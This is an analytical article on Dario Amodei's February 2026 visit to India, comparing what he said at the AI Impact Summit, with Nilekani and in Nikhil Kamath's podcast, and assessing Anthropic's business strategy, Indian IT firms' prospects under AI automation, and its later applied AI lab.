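# Dario Amodei on India's role in AI: his comments during the February 2026 visit

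## The February 2026 visit and what Amodei said at each event

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, travelled to India in February 2026 to open an office in Bengaluru and speak at the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting in New Delhi. In his summit speech, which lasted about five minutes, he said that India had a central role in handling both the benefits and the risks of AI. During the visit he also gave a podcast interview of more than an hour, in which he said that Anthropic wanted Indian companies as partners and not only Indian consumers as customers, and that governments should regulate AI.

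Amodei trained in physics and biophysics. He turned to AI because he was starting to despair that biology was too complicated for humans to understand, according to an interview transcript published by The Singju Post (2026). He worked at Baidu and Google, then led research at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. In 2021 he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic. *How Modi's AI handholding moment backfired as Sam and Dario refused to play along* (O'Brien, 2026) recounts that the new company promised a clearer focus on safety. Anthropic makes most of its money by selling to other businesses.

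Anthropic sells Claude, a family of AI models and the assistant and coding tools that run on them. The strongest Claude models are frontier models, meaning that they are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Other companies can build Claude into their own software through an API, a paid interface that lets their programs send requests to the model and receive its answers. This is usually what Amodei means when he talks about Indian start-ups building on Claude.

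His interviewer, Nikhil Kamath, is an investor who co-founded the Indian stockbroker Zerodha and hosts the podcast "People by WTF". The Morung Express' *Elon Musk features in new teaser of Nikhil Kamath's upcoming podcast episode* previewed an earlier episode with Musk. Kamath told Amodei that he speaks to aspiring Indian entrepreneurs and to people of 20 or 25 who are choosing what to study, and that he was investing in an Indian data-centre business. This probably explains much of the interview's heavy focus on companies and careers.

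### The summit in New Delhi

The India AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre, a day longer than planned. It was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris, and the first held in the Global South (the developing countries, mainly of Asia, Africa and Latin America).

The summit series began with the existential risks of frontier AI, but by New Delhi it had moved to what Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, calls "something quite different", the practical effects of AI on the world. Amlan Mohanty, who advises the Indian government on AI policy, told Jett and Perlo (2026) for *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that the meeting still dealt with safety but broadened the term to cover jobs and economic change. He pointed to two voluntary commitments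 made there, one on using data to measure AI's economic impact and one on improving models across languages and cultures. Amodei's speech offered India help with both, so at least part of what he said about India's role followed the host's agenda.

More than 250,000 people registered. At least 20 heads of state and government came, but the American and Chinese leaders did not. The senior American official present, Michael Kratsios of the White House, warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control" in AI. Jett and Perlo also reported overcrowding, long lines, visa trouble and traffic jams. An Indian university had to leave after a staff member passed off a Chinese robot dog as the university's own work.

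### From October 2025 to the Kamath interview

Amodei had visited India once before on Anthropic's business. On 11 October 2025 he met Prime Minister Narendra Modi in New Delhi to discuss the company's expansion. According to PMINDIA (2025), the prime minister's official website, Amodei "appreciated India's proactive approach to AI policy". This is the government's paraphrase, and it doesn't specify which policies he meant. Amodei later told Kamath that he also met all the major Indian IT companies on that trip.

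The February visit began in Bengaluru, where Anthropic opened an office on Monday 16 February, its second in Asia after Tokyo, with Irina Ghose as managing director for India. The company also announced partnerships with Indian businesses and charities. That afternoon Amodei spoke at its Builder Summit, an invitation-only event for developers and founders. Business Today (2026) reported that he was struck by how Indian developers could try things out, drop what failed and learn from it more quickly than developers in many other countries.

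On Thursday 19 February, Amodei appeared twice at the summit in New Delhi. His keynote was scheduled for 10 am. At 11:15 he joined a conversation with Nandan Nilekani, co-founder and chairman of the software company Infosys and the architect of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. The lawyer Rahul Matthan moderated. During the conversation, Amodei wondered aloud whether India's economy could grow by 20 or 25 per cent. Infosys and Anthropic had announced a partnership that week.

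The Kamath interview came out on 24 February. Neither man gives a recording date, but it was most likely between 16 and 18 February, since Amodei was in Bengaluru on the 16th and in New Delhi on the 19th. Kamath writes in his episode notes that he "sat down with Dario Amodei in Bangalore", and in the conversation he says they are in the northern part of the city. Amodei says it is his second time in India, after October. Kamath puts Anthropic's worth at "400 billion or 380 billion" dollars. The Week's *Anthropic opens Bengaluru office announces new partnerships in India* (2026) mentioned on 16 February that a funding round at a $380 billion valuation was already complete.

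If that is right, he spoke to Kamath before he gave the keynote, although the public heard the keynote first. The interview therefore would not reflect second thoughts about the speech.

### The hand-holding moment and the June remark

Later on 19 February, Modi called 13 technology leaders on stage, took the hands of the two nearest him and gestured for the whole row to join hands and raise their arms. Amodei stood next to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. For several seconds the two avoided each other's hands, and then each raised a fist. A clip of the moment went viral as a symbol of the rivalry between their companies, which had intensified that month when Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's move into advertising. Altman said afterwards that he had been confused about what they were supposed to do. Anthropic declined to comment, O'Brien reported.

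Amodei gave his own account four months later, in a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang uploaded on 17 June 2026. The Wire's *'Narendra Modi Suddenly Telling Everyone to Hold Hands'* (2026) has the transcript. Chang asked what had happened on stage, and he replied that the summit was "extremely disorganised". He said the leaders came up at the last minute, someone changed the order they were standing in, and after a photograph they were told to hold hands. He added, "I am not saying anything bad about India in particular", and said that all international summits with heads of state are like this.

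Leaders of Congress, the main opposition party, began sharing the clip two days later. One of them, Abhishek Singhvi, said the summit had been for "Artificial Image Management". Amit Malviya, who runs information technology for Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), answered that Congress was circulating an edited clip "to malign the hugely successful AI Summit", as Sunil (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls India's AI Summit 'disorganized'*.

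Malviya is right that the transcript includes a caveat, and the caveat changes the tone. But it does not retract the description. Amodei said that this summit was badly organised and that others are too, and reporters had described much the same confusion in February. He was talking about logistics, in reply to a question about an awkward photograph, and not about whether India matters to AI or to AI policy. The exchange is weak evidence that his praise in February was insincere.

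### Which claim belongs to which event

In the interview, Kamath described growing up in Bengaluru during the boom in IT services, the industry that builds, integrates and maintains software for clients who are mostly abroad, and then asked, "what is India's role in all this?" Amodei talked only about companies in his answer: whom he had met, what Anthropic could supply them, and what they know about the Indian market that Anthropic does not. No one in the interview called India a player in AI policy, though Kamath's question came close to inviting that description.

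Amodei discusses regulation in a different part of the interview, where he uses American examples and never says what laws India should pass. He cites SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to disclose their safety tests, and mentions disagreements with the US administration over AI policy. The only non-American laws he mentions are European rules on keeping personal data inside a country's borders, in answer to a question about data centres.

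Amodei does give India a part in policy in his keynote. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), he says that India has "an absolutely central role to play" in both the opportunities and the risks, and that as the world's largest democracy it can be "a partner and leader" in addressing the security and economic risks. He proposes joint work on testing models and on studying jobs. He does not call for regulation in the keynote, and he does not say there or in the remarks discussed above that he wants India to help regulate frontier models.

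| What Amodei said | Where he said it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic wants to work with Indian companies, while many others see India as a source of consumers | Kamath interview; he also spoke of partnership with Indian enterprises in the Nilekani conversation |
| Indian IT firms and start-ups can keep some advantages as AI takes over more of the work | Kamath interview |
| Governments should regulate AI, with California's SB 53 as the example | Kamath interview |
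| India has a central role in AI's opportunities and risks, and can be a partner and leader on the risks | Summit keynote |
| India might reach growth of 20 or 25 per cent a year | Nilekani conversation |
| AI is improving exponentially or is already close to human-level intelligence | Kamath interview, summit keynote and Nilekani conversation |
| The summit was "extremely disorganised" | Bloomberg interview, June 2026 |

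### The forecast behind the claims about India

Amodei's statements in India rest on a prediction that he gave most fully in the keynote. He said only a small number of years remain before "AI models surpassing the cognitive capabilities of most humans for most things". He calls this "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a set of AI agents that are more capable than most people at most things and can coordinate at superhuman speed. He complained to Kamath that society was not facing up to this. "It's as if this tsunami is coming at us," he said, adding that people explain it away as a trick of the light.

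Amodei is extrapolating from what he sees as ten years of exponential improvement in AI. He calls this a sort of Moore's law for intelligence, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The trend follows from what researchers call scaling laws, which he explained to Kamath by comparison with a chemical reaction whose ingredients are data, computing power and model size. If one runs short, the reaction stops, but if a developer increases them in proportion, the model gets better at translating, writing code or answering questions about a story. He said that he saw the first signs of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and that the methods added since then have not changed the pattern much.

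Past progress gives the extrapolation some support. Amodei pointed out that five years before the interview, nobody could ask a computer for a one-page essay on a question of their choosing, or for a working new feature in a program. He also told Kamath that over the past decade, simply extending the curve had repeatedly led to conclusions that almost no one believed. But he didn't argue in either the speech or the interview that the ingredients will keep growing at the same rate. Predicting when the curve will cross the level of "most humans" also requires a scale that fits both people and models. The usual scale is a benchmark, a standard test, and Amodei himself warned Kamath that benchmarks can mislead. He said some models, particularly Chinese ones, had scored very highly on the public software tests and much worse on one that their makers had not seen. He meant this as a criticism of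 competitors, but it is also a reason to be careful with any developer's curve.

The prediction also covers only cognitive work, the kind someone can do at a computer. Amodei treats robotics as a separate development that will come at some point. He calls it "possible, maybe even likely" that AI will in the long run be better than people at basically everything, including physical work, but he doesn't say when.

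He also doesn't expect the economy to change as fast as the models do. In New Delhi, Matthan suggested that he had walked back his earlier enthusiasm. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Fireside Conversation* (2026), Amodei distinguishes what the technology can do from how long it takes to spread into everyday use. He said the economic impact could grow much larger even if progress stopped that day, because businesses are slow to adopt new tools, and he thought this was even more true of the developing world.

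Amodei can imagine more growth for India as AI models become more capable, but it also becomes harder to say what Indian software firms will still have to sell.

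## A partner for businesses rather than a consumer market

Amodei also counts Indian software firms among the customers he most wants. When Kamath asked about India's role, Amodei began by saying of Anthropic that "its job is to serve other companies." He said many other companies come to India as consumer companies and see it as "a place to obtain consumers". Anthropic would rather supply its tools to Indian companies and help them build their own.

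Amodei's reason, according to The Singju Post's transcript, is that Indian companies know the Indian market better than Anthropic does and are better at what they already do, "whether that's consulting, systems integration, or building IT tools". Systems integration means getting separate pieces of software to work together. If an Indian bank wants Claude to check loan applications, for example, someone has to connect it to the bank's records, test it on real cases and teach the staff to use it. A local firm that has maintained the bank's software for years can probably do that better than a team from Anthropic.

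Amodei also called Anthropic "a platform company" after Kamath asked whether it would need its own email and chat services to compete with Google. He meant that many people build on Claude, though he added that Anthropic sometimes builds products itself.

### What "more than a market" could mean

Saying that Anthropic treats India as more than a market could mean at least three things. India could be a sales channel, where local firms buy Claude, build it into their services and pass it on to their own clients. It could be a testing ground, where Anthropic tries out products before selling them elsewhere. Or it could be a co-developer, which helps build the technology and keeps a good share of the earnings.

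Amodei's words best fit the idea of Indian firms as a sales channel. He wants to "provide our tools to them", and he counts among their strengths their "go-to-market abilities", meaning their skill at reaching and winning customers. On this reading, India is still a market, but Anthropic reaches much of it through other companies.

News reports about Amodei's view of India have used the phrases "test lab" and "testing ground". He uses neither in the transcript of the Kamath interview, so in accounts of that conversation they are the reporters' wording. The closest he comes is saying that Anthropic releases a new model every two or three months, and that each release lets a start-up try something that failed before because the models were too weak. The start-up is running that experiment on its own product and at its own risk, as a start-up in Berlin would. His praise in Bengaluru for developers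 who quickly drop what fails was also about Indians testing their own ideas.

The case for India as a co-developer is a little stronger. Amodei talked about helping Indian companies build tools and services that run on Claude, but he did not offer them a part in training the models, ownership or a share of Anthropic's revenue. Irina Ghose, the head of Anthropic's Indian business, went further when Anthropic announced her appointment, saying that India had "a real opportunity to shape how AI is built and deployed at scale". Amodei's answer to Kamath supports her claim about how AI is deployed much better than her claim about how it is built.

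Kamath also raised data as something a country might contribute to the models themselves. He compared Anthropic to a restaurant and data to its vegetables, and asked whether countries would start charging more for their data. Amodei thought data in the usual sense was becoming less central. Models now learn a lot by trial and error, for instance by attempting mathematics problems and finding out which attempts work, and much of the remaining data is on the open web. He made an exception for data in particular languages, which "can be important".

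More than a billion Indians speak one of over a dozen officially recognised languages, but AI models still work better in English. In about August 2025, Anthropic began compiling better training data in ten of these languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Urdu, and it reported in February that its models had improved as a result. It was also working with Indian non-profits on tests of how well the models handle local tasks. This work gives Indians some influence over Claude, but it is far from joint development, and better Hindi also makes Claude easier to sell in India.

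### Who uses Claude in India

Anthropic's contrast with consumer companies is less sharp than Amodei suggested. India is the second-largest market for Claude.ai, the website and app open to the general public and Anthropic's closest equivalent to ChatGPT. In October 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic to Enter India with Bengaluru Office in the Coming Months* reported that only the United States was ahead of India in consumer use of Claude. Outlook Business' *After OpenAI and Google, Anthropic Plans India Foray with B’luru Office* reported the same month that Anthropic's plans included expanding both consumer and enterprise deployments.

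However, many of these consumers seem to use Claude for work. Nearly half of Claude use in India consists of computer and mathematical tasks, which Anthropic describes as building applications, modernising systems and shipping finished software. Education and teaching make up another 12 per cent of Claude.ai use. Anthropic counts a programmer at an IT firm who pays for a personal Claude subscription as a consumer, even if they use it for their job. Use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had already risen fivefold in India between June and October 2025, according to the PMINDIA note on Amodei's meeting with Modi. When Anthropic announced the expansion, it said that technical use was unusually high in India and that it hoped to speed up the work of the IT firms that sell services abroad.

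This is decent evidence for Amodei's description of the Indian business, although it doesn't come from the sales to companies that he was talking about. It would be stronger if Anthropic reported individual subscriptions separately from company contracts.

India's second place also owes a lot to its large population. *Explained*, an article by Lakshmi T (2026) in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, reports that India accounted for 5.8 per cent of Anthropic's "customer base" in 2025. The number is probably a share of use rather than a count of customers, since a count would give a student and an airline the same weight. About 18 per cent of the world's people live in India, so if the country has 5.8 per cent of the use, its use per head is only about a third of the world average. The gap would be wider if the average left out countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

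India's low use of Claude per person can support either view. It fits the idea that Claude there is mostly a tool for a fairly small group of technical workers. But a company looking for consumers would also welcome a country this large where most people have yet to try its product.

Revenue would be better evidence, but Anthropic has said less about it. In February, the company said that its run-rate revenue in India, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had doubled since it announced its expansion in October. Ghose put the growth slightly lower, at "almost double", in The Week's *Entrepreneurial energy and technical acumen is unique in India* (2026). Amodei told Kamath that both revenue and the number of users had doubled since his October visit, which he placed three or three and a half months earlier, though it was about four.

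None of them gave an amount or said what share of Anthropic's revenue comes from India. Kamath put the whole company's revenue at about $15 billion a year. If India's share of revenue matched its share of use, it would bring in roughly $870 million a year. The true figure is probably well below that, because use of Claude.ai includes free accounts and the largest businesses that pay for Claude are in richer countries. Doubling in four months is fast, but Kamath also said that Anthropic's total revenue was going up "really, really fast", so India may only have kept pace with the rest of the company.

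### The comparison with OpenAI

Amodei didn't name the companies that come to India to find consumers, but OpenAI is the obvious candidate. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in India around the time of the summit, or roughly 7 per cent of the population. Amodei gave no comparable number for Claude.

The two companies also have different ways of making money from people who can't afford a subscription. Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic dislikes advertising, the business OpenAI was moving into, because a model that knows its users well could be used to manipulate them or to sell their data. "If you're not paying for the product, you're the product," he said. A company that refuses advertising needs someone to pay for each user, and in a country where incomes are low, that will often be an employer or a client. Anthropic's preference for business customers therefore follows from how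 it has chosen to make money.

Amodei's views on price also fit a focus on businesses. He told Kamath that customers strongly prefer the best model and that, within a range, "price doesn't matter that much". He compared the choice to hiring the best programmer in the world rather than the 10,000th best. This may well be true of a company whose engineers cost far more than the software they use, but it is much less likely to be true of an Indian student, who might be happy with a weaker model if it is free.

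The difference is also partly accidental. In 2022 Anthropic had an early version of Claude but held it back for fear of setting off an arms race. ChatGPT came out first, and Amodei said that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". A company that has fallen behind with consumers has good reason to play down their importance. The strategy is no worse for Indian firms because of this, and may be better, since a supplier that depends on business customers has more to lose by treating them badly.

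But OpenAI also sells to businesses. It has made its own business and infrastructure deals in India, and it recruits there for much the same work as Anthropic. Makhana Mornings' *What global AI companies are hiring for in India* (2026) compared job advertisements from 20 November. OpenAI wanted a manager in Bengaluru to lead a team of engineers who help large customers move from considering an AI model to using it in their daily operations. Anthropic wanted someone in the same city to help companies in India and the wider Asia-Pacific region work out where Claude fits, connect it to their existing systems and test how well it does their tasks. Of the three employers compared, only Databricks, an American data company, was advertising for people to build AI tools.

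Three advertisements are a small sample, and they were for vacancies, not appointments. Still, it would be hard to tell from the two job descriptions which company sees India as a market and which sees it as a partner. The companies differ mainly in their mix of customers there. OpenAI has a very large consumer audience and is adding business customers, while Anthropic concentrates on businesses but also has many individual users.

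### Whether selling to businesses is still selling

Anthropic's own examples show that its relationship with Indian businesses can be an ordinary one between seller and customer. Air India uses Claude Code to help its developers finish custom software faster and at lower cost. This is useful to the airline, but it is a purchase much like any other software licence. Anthropic calls its advertised Bengaluru job a "pre-sales" position. Ghose came to the company from Microsoft India, where she was managing director and led the adoption of AI by large Indian organisations. American software companies have sold through Indian integrators for decades, and they also call those integrators partners.

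The reply is that a partner keeps part of the value, which a consumer subscription does not allow. Suppose an Indian firm charges a client $100 for a project and spends $10 on Claude. The firm has the other $90 to cover wages and other costs and to keep as profit. If a consumer pays $10 for a subscription, nearly all of it goes to Anthropic. Among the customers Anthropic named in February, Cognizant, an American IT services company with a large Indian workforce, comes closest to this model. It is giving Claude to 350,000 employees worldwide and also helps its own clients adopt AI, which it can charge for.

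This reply is correct but incomplete. Other things being equal, a dollar Anthropic earns through an Indian integrator comes with more income for India than a dollar it earns from a subscriber. But the $90 in the example is not guaranteed. Anthropic sets the price of Claude, it can sell to the client directly, and a better model may do some of the work the client used to pay the integrator for. Amodei admitted to Kamath that Anthropic would not promise to stay out of its customers' businesses.

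The reply also undervalues consumers a bit. A student in Patna who learns algebra from a free chatbot pays nothing and may gain a great deal, and that gain stays in India too, even though it isn't anyone's revenue. It is an open question whether India does better with 100 million people using a free product or with a smaller number of firms selling services built on a paid one, and Amodei didn't try to answer it.

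"Partner" would mean more than "good customer" if it came with some say over the product or some claim on its earnings. Amodei mentioned neither in the interview.

### Staff and servers since February

Anthropic has since expanded its Indian operation, mostly in ways that help it sell. Ghose's appointment in January was the first of three senior hires in seven months. Amlan Mohanty, the government adviser who had commented on the summit's agenda, joined in April as head of policy and external affairs. On 13 August the company announced Rajat Pandit, an AI infrastructure executive, as head of applied AI for India. Lakshmi T describes the aim as moving Indian companies from experiments to regular use. The three jobs cover running the business, dealing with government and making the product work for customers, and none is a research post.

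The company also arranged for Claude to run on computers inside India. Until this year, Anthropic handled inference (running a trained model to answer requests) abroad for Indian customers. Open Magazine's *The Indianisation of Anthropic* explains that many Indian industries could not use Claude effectively for that reason. Local inference opens the service to banks, insurers and government agencies, which work under strict rules.

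Anthropic rents capacity in Amazon's Indian data centres through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and does not own the machines. This makes Claude available to more Indian customers, but it moves none of the model's development to India and gives the country only limited independence.

### The applied AI lab

The strongest sign that Anthropic's interest in India went beyond sales came on 3 December 2026, when the company announced that it would open an "applied frontier AI lab" there in early 2027. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, presented the plan during a three-day visit in which he also met S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry. *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026), an agency report in Prokerala, quotes Cuéllar as saying "We're starting small", so that Anthropic's engineers could work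 with Indian institutions "on the hard problems they've chosen to take on".

Anthropic will hire a small team of local engineers to work with its teams elsewhere. The engineers will begin with a few projects for central and state government agencies, research institutions and non-profits. These may include easier access to public services, better defences against cyberattacks, and help for health workers, farmers and teachers in their own languages. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026), an Anthropic executive said the first projects could involve government portals.

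Anthropic is already helping the National e-Governance Division, a government body, to modernise how India builds and runs online public services. It also works with CERT-In, the national team that responds to computer security incidents. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic To Set Up Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* (2026), the company describes the lab as the next step in these projects. Anthropic is also training people. It certified almost 5,000 at its partner organisations in August, and has promised to support Modi's aim of teaching AI skills to 10 million citizens.

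The lab is very unlikely to train frontier models. The "frontier" in its name seems to refer to the models its engineers will use. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic to Open an Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* that engineers at the lab, which will be in both Bengaluru and Delhi, will work with Anthropic's existing models "rather than pursuing open-ended research". The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost reports in *Anthropic计划在印度设立应用前沿AI实验室，预计2027年初运营* (2026) that the lab will not develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. However, Faisal may be paraphrasing loosely, and TMTPost credits only unnamed reports. The Prokerala report doesn't address the question, but it describes only uses of AI. The team's small size also suggests that the lab won't train frontier models, which takes many researchers and enormous computing power.

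The headline of INDIA New England News' *Anthropic to Open Applied AI Research Lab in India in Early 2027* (2026) does call it a research lab, though the article describes only practical projects. The headline could still prove right in one sense, because the lab may support more science like the antivenom work that researchers at the Indian Institute of Science already do with Claude. Research on how to build a better Claude would come much closer to making India a co-developer, but no one has announced any.

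The lab comes closer than anything in the interview to making India a testing ground. Cuéllar wants Anthropic's engineers to learn from Indian institutions and then "help scale what works to millions of people across India". Faisal goes further and presents the lab as a bet that systems that solve public problems in India will work for large populations everywhere. This is Faisal's interpretation, as Cuéllar spoke only about spreading successful projects within India.

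Indian institutions choose the problems if the lab works as Cuéllar described. This gives them more influence than an ordinary customer has, at least over how Anthropic's local engineers spend their time. But the institutions he had in mind are ministries, universities and charities, whereas Amodei had offered partnership to companies. The lab gives Indian software firms little indication of how much of their work they will keep.

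## What Indian IT firms and start-ups keep when AI does more of the work

Amodei expects Indian companies to keep the parts of their business that competitors cannot easily copy, which investors call moats. For example, if a contractor has looked after a bank's software for 15 years, its staff know which systems tend to fail and which manager has to approve a repair. A cheaper rival might need years to learn the same things. Speaking with Kamath, Amodei said that IT services firms would lose some moats while others would become more valuable, and he told start-ups not to build a business without one.

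### Kamath's steam engine

Kamath explained his doubts about IT services by comparing the firms to steam engine operators. The engine made people more productive and at first needed an operator, but the operator mattered less as machinery improved. He asked whether the IT firms now working with Anthropic were "much like the man behind the steam engine ten years from now". If AI tools became simple enough for anyone to use, clients would have no reason to pay these firms to operate them.

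In The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei acknowledged that agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, will definitely automate a wider range of work. He called this a problem for Anthropic and for consumers too. But he thought other advantages would matter more as software became easier to write. He said that models have done little in the physical world so far. He also said that many IT firms are consultants with relationships in India and abroad, and that they know how institutions work, so they can get a new system into use faster than an outsider could. He suspected there were other competitive advantages nobody had thought of yet. He concluded that companies "will need to adapt very fast", and that those that do will keep some of their advantages.

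A firm in Bengaluru that maintains software for an insurer in Ohio does little work in the physical world, so the argument that Indian IT services firms will keep an advantage as AI does more of the work rests almost entirely on their relationships and their knowledge of institutions.

Kamath said he wasn't fully convinced. He was already using AI to handle some of his own conversations, and he thought agents might soon maintain most business relationships. Amodei answered that every chain of companies ends with consumers, so "at the end of the day you have to deal with people". This is a weak answer for IT services, because the contractor that maintains a bank's ledger never meets the bank's depositors.

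Amodei then conceded much of Kamath's point about the long run when he said AI may eventually exceed people at basically everything, including "the human touch". His own forecast for the next few years makes the problem more urgent, because learning how a bank approves a new system is cognitive work. People do it by reading documents, sitting in meetings and remembering who objected last time. An agent with access to the bank's files and email could probably learn much of this too.

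Amodei advised taking things "one step at a time" by seeing what AI does today and adapting to that. This is sensible advice for someone running a company, but Kamath had asked about ten years from now.

Accountability is a better defence of relationships, though Amodei didn't offer it. A bank may want a supplier it can sue, with a named person who answers the phone when payments stop. This could remain valuable even after AI can do all the technical work, but it would require far fewer people than these firms now employ.

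### Amdahl's law and who earns the money

Amodei backed his claim about new moats with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. The other parts take up a growing share of the total time, until they largely determine how fast the whole process runs. The formula is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that improves, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

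Suppose coding takes 40 days of a 100-day software project, and AI makes coding ten times faster, so it takes 4 days. The other 60 days, spent finding out what the client wants, agreeing a design, testing and getting approvals, don't change. The project now takes 64 days, so it runs about 1.56 times faster, and the other work takes up about 94 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent. Even if coding took no time, the project would run only 1.67 times faster.

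Anthropic reports that CRED, an Indian financial app, delivered new features twice as fast with Claude Code. By Amdahl's law, Claude must have sped up work that used to take at least half of the development time, because doing half of a job instantly would only double the overall speed.

The Core's account of the New Delhi summit, *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026), includes a more extreme case from Vishal Sikka, a former Infosys chief executive who founded the AI company Vianai. He described a developer who rebuilt a large public service alone in 14 days, work that had previously taken 15 people nine months. That is about 20 times faster, so the parts AI did not speed up can have taken no more than about 5 per cent of the original time. This is a single anecdote from someone who sells AI, and rebuilding a service is easier than designing it the first time. But if many projects turn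 out like this, firms will have little slow work left to specialise in.

Amodei uses Amdahl's law correctly, since understanding the client does become a larger part of the job when coding gets faster. But the law identifies only the bottleneck, not who earns money from it. A bottleneck gives a company a moat only if that company can clear it and few others can. The slowest step in a bank's project may belong to the bank's own compliance department, in which case the contractor earns nothing from it. Or a dozen firms may be equally good at the slow step and drive the price down.

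The firm's income also depends on how it charges. If it bills by the day, its income from the project in the example falls by 36 per cent, even though its staff now spend nearly all their time on the supposedly valuable part. To make up the loss, it has to raise its daily rate or find 56 per cent more projects. If it charges a fixed price, it can keep the savings, at least until a competitor offers the client a lower price.

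### Doing 5 per cent of the task

Later in the interview, Amodei said that someone who does only 5 per cent of a task can still do well, because AI does the other 95 per cent "and so you become 20 times more productive". This is Amdahl's law again, with p at 0.95 and the AI's share assumed to take no time. If AI did its share only ten times faster than a person would, and the person had to wait for it, the gain would be about sevenfold.

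Making each worker 20 times as productive does not guarantee work for every worker. If a person now does 5 per cent of each task, total hours of human work stay the same only if companies complete 20 times as many tasks. That multiple rises quickly as AI takes over the last few per cent.

| Share of each task that AI does | Output needed to keep human hours steady |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
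| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Amodei acknowledged that it "becomes harder" when AI does 99 per cent of the work. In Sikka's example, 15 people worked for nine months on something that later took one person two weeks. At that rate, it would take roughly 290 such projects to provide the same amount of human work.

Twentyfold growth is less demanding than it sounds. If a system that used to cost $1 million now costs $50,000, a client that buys 20 of them spends as much as before. Human hours could hold steady if clients kept their software budgets the same, found enough useful things to build, and still spent nearly all the money on people. I expect the last condition to fail first, because some of the budget now goes to the company that makes the model.

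Amodei called this zone "comparative advantage". In economics, comparative advantage is the reason people who are worse at everything can still gain from trade. The better producer has limited time, so both sides gain when each specialises. This is a good reason to think people will still have work to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay what it pays now.

### Radiologists

Amodei used radiology as an example of people keeping their jobs after AI masters the technical part. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Amodei told Kamath that AI had become better at scans, but that there were no fewer radiologists. He said that they now "walk the patient through the scan" and that the most technical part of the job has gone away.

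He is right about the number of jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the United States has about 10 per cent more active radiologists than ten years ago. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Hinton has since said he meant only image analysis. Other imaging jobs are also hard to fill. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians.

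But Amodei is mostly wrong about the reason. Radiologists still read scans. The American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be responsible if an AI missed a tumour. The tools also save less time than their test scores suggest. Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a 2017 model, can detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. Yet in May 2026 Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* described imaging algorithms that still needed extensive human oversight and were not easing workloads fast enough.

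Rising demand also helped radiologists keep their hours. Their caseloads grew 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made imaging cheaper and faster. But that is far short of a twentyfold increase. Radiologists kept their hours mainly because AI took over so little of their work, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens when it takes over 95 per cent.

Hospitals are also short of radiologists, so they buy AI to get through more scans rather than to replace radiologists, according to a market report covered in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). The same report found that insurers' payments determine which tools are widely used. Indian software firms have much less protection of this kind. Banks and telecom companies must satisfy regulators about their systems, but no public insurer requires a licensed engineer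 to read code before it pays for it.

Even radiologists who keep their jobs may be paid less. Wendie Berg, a physician, suggested in a podcast that autonomous AI could bring "dramatic shifts in compensation" for breast radiologists, since most of them are now paid by the volume of their work. Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) reported the remark in October.

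Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies physicians' work, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the lesson of radiology is that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run, as long as AI doesn't make a "quantum leap" to artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level ability in all areas. Amodei thinks something very like that is a few years away. If he is right, his own example of radiology will stop being reassuring at about that time.

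### The February sell-off and the Infosys deal

Investors had taken a gloomier view of Indian IT shortly before Amodei arrived. Anthropic had just released tools to automate legal, sales and marketing work in Claude Cowork, its assistant for people who don't write code. On 4 February the Nifty IT index, which tracks ten large Indian IT companies, fell 5.87 per cent to 36,345.65, according to Dutta's *Indian IT Stocks Plunge as AI Disruption Fears Spread* (2026). By the end of that week Infosys shares had fallen 8.2 per cent and Tech Mahindra shares 7.1 per cent, according to Rediff's *Worst Week In 4 Months* (2026).

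The index fell again on 12 February, at one point by about 6 per cent. Rediff's *What Caused Nifty IT's 6% Fall On Thu?* (2026) put the sector's loss since 4 February at Rs 4.6 trillion, or roughly $50 billion. The Free Press Journal reported that shares in Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the companies, dropped to Rs 2,750, their lowest in a year.

Anthropic was only one cause of the falls. Investors were also losing hope of an early cut in American interest rates, and the index had already fallen 12.6 per cent in 2025, according to Infinity Compliance's *Nifty IT slides to four-month low* (2026). But a new product from Anthropic set off the first fall, and fear of its tools contributed to the second. When Amodei told Kamath a few days later that AI could "enhance" these companies, he was reassuring firms whose shares Anthropic had helped push down and which he hoped to have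 as customers.

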